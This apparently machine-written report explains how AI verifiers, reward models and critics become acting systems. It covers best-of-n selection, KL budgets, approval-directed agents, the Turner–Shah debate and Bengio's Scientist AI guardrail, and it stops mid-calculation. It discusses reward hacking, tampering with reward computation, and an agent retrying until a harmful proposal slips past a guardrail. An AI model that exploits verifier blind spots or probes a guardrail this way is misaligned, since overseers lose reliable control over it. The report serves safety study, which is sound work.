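# Turning AI verifiers and critics into systems that act

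## Verifiers, generators and the ways to turn one into the other

A verifier is a system that takes a task and a candidate answer and returns a score or a verdict of accept or reject. A generator produces the answers, which may be texts, plans or actions. Papers on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for what it does, call the generator a policy. Developers use verifiers to filter answers, to grade models and to supply the signal from which generators learn. A verifier by itself only grades answers, but a few lines of code can make it part of a system that acts, for example by drawing a hundred proposals from a generator and carrying out the one the verifier scores highest.

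The simplest verifiers, such as unit tests for a program or an answer key for a sum, involve no learning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these rule-based checkers need a known answer or a precise specification. Many tasks have neither. Learned verifiers cover those tasks, but they make mistakes that nobody programmed into them.

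### One school problem, four roles

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all the roles with one math problem. Tim cancels his $60 cable package and takes up streaming. Netflix costs him $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. The task is to work out how much he saves. The bundle costs $16, so his streaming total is $26 and he saves $34. A language model overlooked the word "each", took the discount off a single $10, and got a total of $18 and a saving of $42.

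The language model that wrote this solution is the generator. A verifier reads the problem and the solution and returns a score, such as the probability that the solution is correct. One standard verifier gave the wrong answer a score of 0.999. A blind spot is a set of bad answers that a verifier scores highly, and solutions that overlook a small word like "each" may well be one for this verifier.

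A reward model is a verifier that has learned from people's preferences between answers and returns a single number for quality. If it gives the solution ending in 34 a score of 3 and the one ending in 42 a score of 1, only the difference between the scores is meaningful. (Liu and colleagues use the terms more loosely, treating "reward model" and "verifier" as synonyms.) A critic is a verifier that explains in words what is wrong. For Tim's bill, it would write that two services at $10 come to $20 before the discount and $16 after it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that wrote out a similar check before giving its verdict, and it gave the wrong solution a score of 0.0015.

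### Training on labels, preferences and critiques

The usual way to train a verifier is to show it many solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this for school mathematics, using GPT-3 models that are now obsolete. They briefly trained a generator on worked solutions, drew 100 solutions from it for each of about 7,500 problems, labelled every solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. With the verifier choosing among 100 solutions, a generator of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one of 175 billion that had no verifier. Labelling took little work because nobody had to read the reasoning, but this also means that some faulty solutions are labelled correct. If a solution to Tim's problem reaches 34 through two errors that cancel out, the verifier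 learns to approve it.

In the common form of this training, the penalty for each labelled solution is minus the natural logarithm of the score if the solution is correct, and minus the natural logarithm of one minus the score if it is not. For the incorrect answer 42, a score of 0.999 would give a penalty of 6.9, and a score of 0.0015 would give almost none. But the penalty applies only to solutions in the training set, which come from a particular generator, so the training does not directly correct a high score for a bad answer that this generator never wrote.

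Many tasks have no correct answer to label. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted good summaries of Reddit posts, so they showed people two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. Their reward model learned by minimising

−log σ(score of the preferred summary − score of the other),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A difference of 2 between two scores amounts to a prediction, at 88%, of which summary a person will choose. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This too is by now an old result, and it was a strong one: people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter summariser, trained for a high score from such a model, to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. For Tim's problem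 the training pair would be the two solutions, and much would depend on the person comparing them. Someone in a hurry could easily prefer the fluent one that ends in 42.

Critics need examples of good criticism, which are harder to find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) created them by having contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well with it. (The equivalent for Tim would be to take a correct solution, introduce an error in the step that depends on "each", and reward the critique that notices.) A critic is therefore already a generator of critiques, and it can make the kinds of mistakes generators make, such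 as when these critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

A critique can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests for this by matching each point in a model's critique with the points human reviewers had made about the same pair of answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead judge a critique by its effect, rewarding it when a generator reads it and then writes a program that passes its tests. A bare score couldn't earn that reward as directly, because it gives the generator no hint of what to repair.

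### Which verifiers can write

A language model's final layer gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Builders of scalar reward models usually replace this layer with a linear projection, which *RRC* (2026) describes as turning the network's last internal representation into a single number. The resulting model can't generate text. It may have learned a good deal about sound solutions to bundling problems, but the only way to use that knowledge is to give it candidate solutions and read their scores. It therefore needs a search procedure around it to produce a solution.

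Some verifiers remain language models and can still write. *Generative Verifiers* trains a model to answer whether a solution is correct and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Because the verdict is an ordinary token, the model keeps its ability to write. The mathematics verifier of Cobbe and colleagues was an intermediate case. Its score came from adjusting the output for one reserved token, while the other tokens still represented ordinary language, and its training kept a language-modelling objective alongside the labels. A verifier's builders therefore decide whether it can write, often for reasons of cost or accuracy and without considering safety. A verifier that can write may still be unable to solve the problems it judges, so experiments have to test that ability separately.

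### Four conversions

Selection is the least intrusive method because it doesn't change any model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). In best-of-n selection, a scaffold (ordinary program code that calls a model and controls what happens to its outputs) draws n answers from a generator and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Suppose four attempts at Tim's problem end in 34, 42, 34 and 26. A majority vote returns 34. If the verifier scores the second attempt at 0.999 and the others lower, selection returns 42, so it can make the system worse than a plain vote.

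A score can also steer or train the generator. In steering, the verifier scores partial solutions and the scaffold extends the promising ones. The generator still supplies every step, and no weights change. In training, the scores serve as rewards for adjusting the generator's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The verifier's weights usually stay fixed. An intermediate method uses the verifier to filter a batch of the generator's answers, then trains the generator to imitate those that pass. Unlike selection, training has effects that last after the verifier is switched off. The generator still tends to produce the kinds of answers the verifier scored highly, including those with errors the verifier missed.

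In revision, the critic gives feedback in words instead of numbers. The generator writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the generator rewrites it using the comments. Xie and colleagues repeat this until the critic's verdict is "correct", so a critic that wrongly accepted Tim's 42 would end the loop at once. Running the loop changes no weights, but training can change the generator's, the critic's or both. Xie and colleagues train the critic and keep the generator fixed. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a critic that advises an agent in the middle of a task. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates between training the critic and training the generator, so that the critic keeps pace as the generator improves. The generator nominally writes every draft,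 but on mathematics the critic of Polezhaev and colleagues drifted into supplying full solutions for the agent to copy.

The last conversion drops the separate generator and asks the verifier's own network to solve the problem, with no candidate answer attached. In the basic version, no weights change, so the network must still be able to generate text. Its training also matters. Zhang and colleagues, for example, include examples of solving problems in their verifier's training by default, so it has practice producing answers as well as judging them.

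Real systems mix these. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single model, freezes one copy as the judge, and trains another copy to write stories the judge prefers.

### Pressure, distance and reward hacking

All four conversions leave a gap between the proxy score, which the verifier assigns, and true quality, which its designers wanted it to measure. An occasional disagreement between the two does limited harm while the verifier only grades ordinary answers. But once a system favours answers because they score well, it also favours answers that the verifier overrates. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the system favours high scores. For best-of-n, n is a natural measure of this pressure, since a verifier choosing from 1,000 answers has far more chances to pick one it overrates than a verifier choosing from four.

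Training has no n, so researchers often measure pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the generator's answers before and after. For each possible answer, one takes the new probability, multiplies it by the logarithm of the new probability over the old, and adds up the results. Suppose that a generator at first answers 34 half the time and 42 half the time, and that after training it answers 34 nine times in ten. Then

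KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If training had made 42 the answer nine times in ten, the result would also be 0.37. KL divergence measures how far the generator has moved and is silent on whether the move was an improvement. It does register how unusual the destination is. Making certain an answer that started at one chance in two costs 0.69 nats, while one that started at one in a thousand costs 6.9.

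This is why developers limit how hard they optimise against the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward to stop the summariser from collapsing into a single kind of output and to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained to judge. Developers can also set a fixed KL budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats training as maximising the proxy score within such a budget. In its model, the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, so squaring that number only roughly doubles the budget.

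KL divergence is only a rough measure, though. For best-of-n, it can be calculated from n with a short formula, and is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 samples and 10 for the best of 60,000. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) finds that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and advises against comparing methods by it. A generator can change a lot in ways that don't affect the score, and a small, well-aimed shift can change its behaviour substantially.

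Reward hacking is raising the proxy score by exploiting its blind spots, without doing the intended task better. A generator that learned to misread discounts because the verifier rewards the misreading would be a small example. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes gaming, where the agent exploits an error in the reward, from tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by overwriting the stored score. A better verifier helps against gaming, while preventing tampering is more a matter of secure software. The paper illustrates gaming with an Atari experiment in which a new agent learned from a frozen, fully trained reward model. The agent's score according to the reward model climbed while its actual game score collapsed.

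The same thing happened with summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries against an early reward model, the summaries improved at first, then got worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. A rising proxy score is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Telling improvement from hacking requires a second measure that was not used in the optimisation, such as fresh human judgments, an answer key, or a larger model used in place of human judges.

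Evidence can help answer three questions about these conversions. The first is which safety properties a verifier has when it only grades, and which of them it keeps once its scores or words decide what happens. The second is whether the search and training methods people use find the verifier's blind spots, and how much optimization pressure that takes. The third is the size of the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. Motwani and colleagues define it as the average quality of the answer a model picks from several of its own, minus the average quality of a single attempt. Leike and colleagues based their research programme on the assumption that evaluating answers is easier than producing them for many tasks, but noted that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as giving it.

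## Arguments about what changes when a judge becomes an actor

A verifier that only grades answers looks safer than a system that acts, for at least five reasons. It outputs very little, often just "accept" or "reject". It takes no actions. Other people or programs choose what it grades. Its errors tend to cancel when someone averages many of its scores. And its training never rewarded it for what happened after its verdicts. The first four reasons depend mostly on how people use the verifier, and only the last depends on how they trained it. Turning a verifier into an actor changes how it is used, so it can remove a safety property even if the weights stay the same.

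### Five reasons to trust a judge

One difference between a judge and an actor is how much information each outputs. Choosing one plan out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, since ten yes-or-no answers can single out one item among 1,024. In best-of-n selection, the verifier therefore contributes at most about 10 bits to a plan that may run to several pages, and the generator supplies the rest. Steering allows the verifier to contribute more. A scaffold that picks among four continuations at each of 50 steps passes on 100 bits, enough to single out one path among about 10³⁰. Training passes on a score for every sampled answer, and a critique contains whole paragraphs. The small number of bits in selection is only slightly reassuring, because 10 bits are enough to pick a disastrous plan if one is among the 1,000.

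Whether a verifier takes actions depends on what its developers connect it to. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence, each a matter of degree. A scaffold that carries out the verifier's top-scored plan adds affordances. It can also add goal-directedness, because the combined system now reliably favours whatever scores well, even if the verifier's network has no preferences.

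A verifier's errors can cancel out when its scores are averaged, but not when a system uses the scores to pick a single answer. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and the verifier's errors on them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The average score will typically be within about 0.1 points of the truth, so an evaluator can use it to estimate how good the generator is. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high, so a scaffold that picks the top-scoring answer will overrate it.

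Whether a system has the fifth property depends on how it was trained. The mathematics verifier of Cobbe and colleagues has it because its training did not depend on how anyone later used its scores. The critics of Xie and colleagues and of Polezhaev and colleagues were rewarded in training for their effect on another system's work, so they lack the property even before anyone connects them to anything.

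| Property of a verifier that only grades | Selection | Steering or training a generator | Revision | Asking the verifier's own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small output | Mostly kept | Weakened, as bits add up over steps or updates | Lost | Lost |
| No actions | Lost if the scaffold carries out the winner | Lost in the same way; a trained generator also keeps the effect afterwards | Weakened, as the generator acts on advice | Lost if anything carries out the answer |
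| Others choose its inputs | Kept | Lost, as the generator's answers come to depend on the scores | Weakened, as each critique shapes the next draft | No candidate answer to judge |
| Errors cancel | Lost | Lost | Weakened, as one wrong acceptance ends the loop | Does not apply |
| No training on consequences | Kept | Kept for a fixed verifier, but training rewards the generator for its effect on the verifier | Lost if developers reward the critic for what the generator does next | Depends on the network's earlier training |

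Losing a property removes a reason for confidence but does not necessarily cause harm. Whether it does depends on the verifier's blind spots and on how hard the rest of the system searches. People who have thought about this for years disagree about both.

### Approval-directed agents

Someone could accept every entry in that table and still want to build an actor out of a judge, because the alternatives look worse. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this case in 2014. His essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles), imagines a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after thinking about it at length, and then takes

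the action a with the highest expected value of Hugh's rating of a.

Hugh does not actually have to rate anything. In the easiest implementation Christiano considers, a question-answering system estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give each action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. A program loops over the actions and takes the one with the highest estimate. This is selection in this report's terms, with a prediction of a person's judgment as the verifier and every available action as a candidate.

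A drawback of this design is that if Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano says the quality of each decision is limited by the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. He hopes to raise that limit by imagining a Hugh who has more time, powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. Hugh could also judge small internal decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, so that the whole system plays better than he does. Arthur could then help define a better overseer for his successor.

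Christiano thinks this is safer than giving Arthur a goal because mistakes are easier to correct. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error and resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act half-heartedly and someone will notice. Arthur has no reason to conceal the problem unless Hugh would approve of concealing it. The design also commits its builders to very little in advance. An agent with a fixed goal may keep a bad decision rule or assumption forever, whereas Arthur will look for and repair flaws in his own design if Hugh would approve of that.

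The essay also shows how an accurate judge can lead to a bad action. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh's ratings are all correct, but the scale leaves out how much worse a collapse is than a detour, so it can work for rating finished journeys and still lead to reckless choices about the next one. If Hugh instead gave 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for any detour, Arthur would take the detour, because crossing would still have an expected rating of only 0.99.

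Hugh's mistakes are a harder problem. He might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that maximises his rating might find that action and take it. Christiano proposes making Arthur's internal reasoning approval-directed too. Arthur would then choose each reasoning step because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would presumably not approve of a search for things he misunderstands. This helps only if Hugh can recognise such a search from its individual steps. Otherwise, he would make the same errors when approving reasoning steps. A related question is whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed parts. Christiano considered this probably the most important question to follow up.

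In another Arbital article, he made a stronger claim about a wider class of systems, which he called act-based agents. He argued that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. In his view, builders only need to get the system's interpretation of what a user wants roughly right, because a wide range of interpretations close to the right one all lead to behaviour such as asking the user and not manipulating them.

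Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought this too optimistic. According to Christiano's account in the comments, Yudkowsky objected that a system predicting human approval would form generalisations. It might predict that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but calculate utility from values that differ somewhat from human ones. It might then do something irreversible, such as killing the users, because that action scored highest. Christiano disagreed, arguing that the prediction that people would endorse their own deaths is obviously bad to a human, so the only question is how hard it would be for a machine to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain.

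Ryan Carey pointed out in the same comments that Christiano's picture is plausible for actions drawn from roughly the range of things humans do, where an action close to a good one is probably good too. But Arthur picks the highest-rated action out of all possible actions, and that may be a strange one, of a kind the predictor has had little chance to learn about. The predictor could be entirely right about "kill the user" and still overrate an action whose description gives no hint that the user will die. Christiano's argument is therefore good evidence about a predictor's typical errors but weak evidence about its errors on the top-rated action.

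### Optimising for the grade

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, turned this worry into an argument against a family of designs that includes approval-directed agents with a rich choice of actions. In his example, an actor proposes plans, and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If training works perfectly, the actor tries, as intended, to find the plans that the grader rates highest. Some highly rated plans are excellent ways to make diamonds. Others exploit the grader's errors, and in a large enough space of plans, Turner expects some of these to score higher than any plan that doesn't. In his view, the actor values diamonds only as a way to get a high evaluation.

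One argument compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first cares about working hard, while the second cares about his mother judging that he works hard, and so has a reason to learn what would fool her. Both may behave well while they have few options, but as they grow more capable, the second child has more ways to convince his mother that he is working hard when he isn't.

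Turner's objection concerns an agent's motivation, not the use of a grader during training. If people reward an agent for attempts at a backflip, the trained network may simply do backflips, without representing the people or their ratings internally. His argument also applies when there is no machine to tamper with, as when the grade is defined as the opinion Albert Einstein would have formed of the plan. Hugh's hypothetical rating is a grade of this sort.

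Clarified this way, Turner's argument applies differently to best-of-n and to training. Best-of-n has no actor with a motive, so a plan that fools the verifier can only turn up by chance. Training could produce a motive of the kind Turner describes, but it could also produce a plain disposition to do the task well. Turner predicts what an agent with that motive would do, but his argument doesn't establish which of the two a particular training run produces. Later sections cover experiments on this question.

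Turner thinks there is about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates with no data behind them. He allows exceptions, such as when only a handful of actions are possible, leaving little room for an input that fools the grader. A grader that gives 1 to a few plans its designers wrote out in advance, and 0 to everything else, also has nothing to exploit. But the system was built to find plans its designers hadn't thought of, which such a grader can't do.

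Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the alternative has a parallel problem, because instilling the value of working hard can also go wrong. The mother might get a child who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer who wants an AI to value diamonds might mistakenly reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. A capable agent that values those pictures will pursue them just as hard as an agent that tries to satisfy a grader pursues high grades. On Shah's account, the danger comes from selecting plans very strongly for something slightly different from what people wanted, whether through a grader that the agent tries to satisfy or through a value instilled by training. To avoid instilling the wrong value, developers need good evaluations during training, so they still have to build a robust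 grader.

Turner answered that the two problems differ in how much imperfection they tolerate. People manage to love their mothers without doing so in some exactly correct way. But when an actor searches for a grader's errors, it needs to find only one badly overrated plan among an enormous number. An agent that values diamonds also has a reason to avoid mistakes about diamonds, while an agent that values grades has a reason to seek out the grader's mistakes. Shah agreed that the designs differ but not that this settles which is better. An imperfect grader might still be robust enough that the actor can't exploit it, particularly if the grader has access to the reasoning behind a plan and the actor's training history as well as the finished text.

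The most useful point in this exchange is that a grader developers use only in training has to withstand only the plans the agent produces in training, while a grader whose output the agent still tries to maximise after release has to withstand every plan the agent ever thinks of, including those it thinks of after becoming much more capable. Shah replies that letting an agent with instilled values grow more capable isn't obviously safe either. Still, the difference counts against conversions that keep a learned score as the permanent target of a system that goes on improving.

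### Would it help to consider only a few plans?

Turner notes that people seldom search all possible plans. They think of two or three and choose the one that feels best. Someone who plans this way uses a grader without making high grades their goal. This might suggest that a scaffold should also consider only a few plans, by keeping n small.

Shah objects that the two or three plans are presumably not drawn at random. An example with invented numbers shows how much their source matters. Suppose one plan in 10,000 from an ordinary generator fools the verifier completely, so that it wins whenever it appears. The chance that at least one such plan is among the candidates is 0.03% with three candidates and 63% with 10,000, so a small n protects well with this generator. But if developers first trained the generator against the same verifier, and one plan in five now fools it, the chance with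 three candidates is 49%. The final selection is no stronger than before, but training has already selected for plans that fool the verifier.

A low n is therefore informative only together with the generator's history. It makes the search less likely to turn up a deceptive plan, but also less likely to turn up an unusually good one. Considering few plans is a sensible precaution if nobody has trained the generator against the verifier. But if the generator can model the verifier and is optimizing for its approval, even a single plan may be the result of a long internal search.

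### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Christiano and Turner both worry about what an actor will do to a judge, while Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators try to ensure that the judge has no aims of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in it. They foresee it helping human scientists, helping to research safer AI, and serving as a guardrail for other AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another agent would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

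A formal version followed in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which describes a predictor that takes a question and a context and returns a probability. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a broad set of initial beliefs on a fixed body of data. Before training, a separate process rewrites the data so that most text becomes a record of who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes a statement that a certain group claimed this in a certain year, and the predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. This is meant to let the predictor learn about people's goals and deceptions without imitating them. For the same reason, the design starts from a randomly initialised network instead of an existing language model. Most of the verifiers in this report started from language models,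 so the argument doesn't apply to them as it stands.

The central requirement is consequence-invariance. Informally, nothing in the training objective, the weight updates or the choice of which saved version to keep may reward or penalise a predictor because of what would happen if someone used its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning towards future outcomes. It also rules out keeping whichever version made the smallest errors after release, since a predictor can reduce its errors by making the world more predictable. The predictor may still learn to estimate what an action would cause, including publishing its own answer. A later training run may also include observations made after release, as ordinary dated records.

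The formal version replaces "because of" with a symmetry. Take futures that share the same past and that the initial beliefs treat alike, and relabel them by some swap σ. Write Q for the predictor and ν for the training process. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

ν(σQ after the step | σQ before it) = ν(Q after the step | Q before it).

Training treats a predictor and its relabelled version the same way. A rule that rewarded predictors for bringing about one of two otherwise interchangeable futures would violate this condition, because it would reward the opposite predictors once those two futures were swapped.

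Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a point that moves left or right along a line. The published prediction affects the odds of each step. A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the point to +5 from both sides, because if it pulls towards +5 from one position, it must pull equally towards −5 from the mirrored position. It could still steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't prevent that. The requirement applies to the training process, since a real predictor will make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to check from a system's outward behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the informal version for later work.

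A judge can also become an actor, more subtly, when its forecasts influence events. If a published forecast can move a market, several different forecasts may each come true once published, so choosing among them means choosing what happens. The design assigns this choice to the scaffold instead of the predictor, and the scaffold must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower estimated risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would also train the predictor on hypothetical questions of the form "if you were to answer q, how likely would the event be?", but they acknowledge that getting accurate answers remains an open problem.

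### The guardrail and its threshold

The guardrail uses the same predictor. Its designers first name a harmful event H. For each answer the scaffold is about to release, the predictor estimates the probability of H if the answer goes out and the probability of H if the system abstains. The scaffold withholds the answer when

logit(probability of H with release) − logit(probability of H with abstention) ≥ α,

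where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds and α is a threshold that the designers set. Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% scores 0.69, and the scaffold withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 40% to 50% scores 0.41 and goes out. The rule is strict about multiplying small risks and rather lenient where harm is already likely, so designers in the second situation would need a much lower threshold. It also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, which is false for, say, a system that warns of emergencies.

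A threshold for each answer doesn't limit the total risk. If 100 releases each added 0.05 to the log-odds of harm, and the effects summed, every release would pass easily, but together they would multiply the odds by about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, on the excess risk of the whole deployment compared with a system that always abstains. They call a predictor dangerous if its deployment behind the guardrail would exceed A_safe. Even the ideal predictor could satisfy the rule for single answers and still exceed A_safe, so staying below it is an additional assumption that someone must check for the case at hand.

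### What the bound assumes

Their main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands by training loss, so that each band holds predictors about equally far from the ideal. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If R_shell is at most one in a million and C_bad is at most 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. If C_bad is instead a million, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

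The short proof applies the two limits in each band and adds the results. It assumes that a finite C_bad exists and that training never reaches a kind of predictor that had no chance of arising at initialisation. The substantive question is whether the two factors are small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

For R_shell, they argue that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that severely harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. If a predictor had a 1% chance of wrongly approving any one turn, and the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly approving all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they call the number illustrative, but it is so small almost entirely because the example treats the errors as independent.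 Learned verifiers have blind spots, and a single tendency to underrate slow manipulation could produce all 10,000 errors. The argument is much more persuasive for harms that require many unrelated mistakes than for harms that one systematic mistake would allow.

Consequence-invariance is the reason for expecting C_bad to be small. If training contains no signal about consequences, it does not directly select for dangerous predictors, and could favour them only through an accidental link with something it does reward, such as a good fit to the data. This expectation is reasonable, and consequence-invariance removes one clear route to a scheming judge. But the strength of the accidental links has to be studied in real networks, because it can't be deduced from incentives. One proposed test is to search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim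 that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

The guarantee is narrow, as its authors acknowledge. It covers misalignment that arises within the predictor. It measures risk by the posterior, so even an ideal predictor may underrate a hazard if the data contain too little about it. It does not cover mistakes from lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, or interactions between several predictors. It also does not rule out using the predictor as part of an agentic system. A scaffold may call an untrusted agent for proposals and the predictor for vetoes, and the whole system may then be an agent even though the predictor is not.

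Turner's argument also applies to that last arrangement, which is the one most developers would want. Suppose a guardrail stops 99% of an agent's harmful proposals, and the agent tries another whenever one is refused. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. This can happen even when the judge has no stake in the outcome, because the agent is searching for the judge's errors. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that the component that generates ideas need not meet the same safety standard as long as a neutral estimator controls what it can do. That is enough only if the estimator's errors are hard to find as well as free of any motive, and the theorem covers only the motive. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety case for agents built on top of the predictor to future work.

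## The mathematics of choosing the best-scored answer

The 63% chance that at least one of 100 harmful proposals gets past a guardrail comes from a formula that also describes best-of-n when it works as intended. If each of n independent attempts has probability p of producing some outcome, the chance that at least one of them produces it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Now suppose the outcome is a correct answer and the verifier is perfect, accepting every correct answer and no wrong one. Best-of-n, which takes only a few lines of scaffold, then succeeds whenever the batch contains a correct answer. With a generator that is right once in 100 tries (p = 0.01), it succeeds 63% of the time with 100 draws and about 99% of the time with 500.

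The formula holds for a single problem but misleads when applied to an average success rate. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) describes a small Llama 3 model that solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct answer to 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Large n helps most with problems that the generator can solve but seldom does. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found many of these in *Large Language Monkeys*, when they drew 10,000 solutions per problem.

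### How far selection moves the generator

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single try. It can only return an answer that the generator proposed, and the chance of the generator proposing a particular answer at least once in n tries is at most n times its chance in one try. If the generator proposes a plan once in a million tries, best-of-1,000 will return it at most once in a thousand runs, even if the verifier scores it above everything else.

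The KL divergence has a limit too. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected answers gives

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Many papers treated it as the exact divergence until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when each possible answer is so improbable that draws almost never repeat, as with long texts. With two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, its value when one answer becomes certain. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment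 In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to a family of other distance measures.

Because the bound on divergence is logarithmic, drawing ten times as many answers raises it by only about 2.3 nats. Beirami and colleagues note that a small divergence means the generator keeps most of its abilities. The gains also level off, since best-of-n beats a single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time by the verifier's own scores, and this limit is already 94% for n = 16.

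Both limits hold for any verifier, including one that prefers the worst answers. Staying close to the generator is therefore reassuring only when even the generator's unusual answers are harmless.

### The ceiling set by false positives

Suppose that a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the scaffold returns one of the accepted answers at random. If t is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

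tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. With p = 0.01, it is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula because it only affects whether the verifier accepts anything. In Iyengar's exact result, the chance of success is this share multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where n is the number of draws and s is the chance that the verifier accepts a random answer. For p = 0.01, success rises from 0.9% with one draw to 5.7% with ten, and by 50 draws it is almost at its ceiling of 8.3%.

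With 500 draws, the batch contains about five correct answers and 495 wrong ones. On average, the verifier accepts 4.5 of the correct answers and 49.5 of the wrong ones. The batch has a 99% chance of containing a correct answer, but the scaffold returns a wrong one 92% of the time.

The same verifier would be perfectly adequate for measuring how good the generator is. It accepts 10.8% of all answers, and an evaluator who knows its error rates can work backwards:

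(0.108 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.01,

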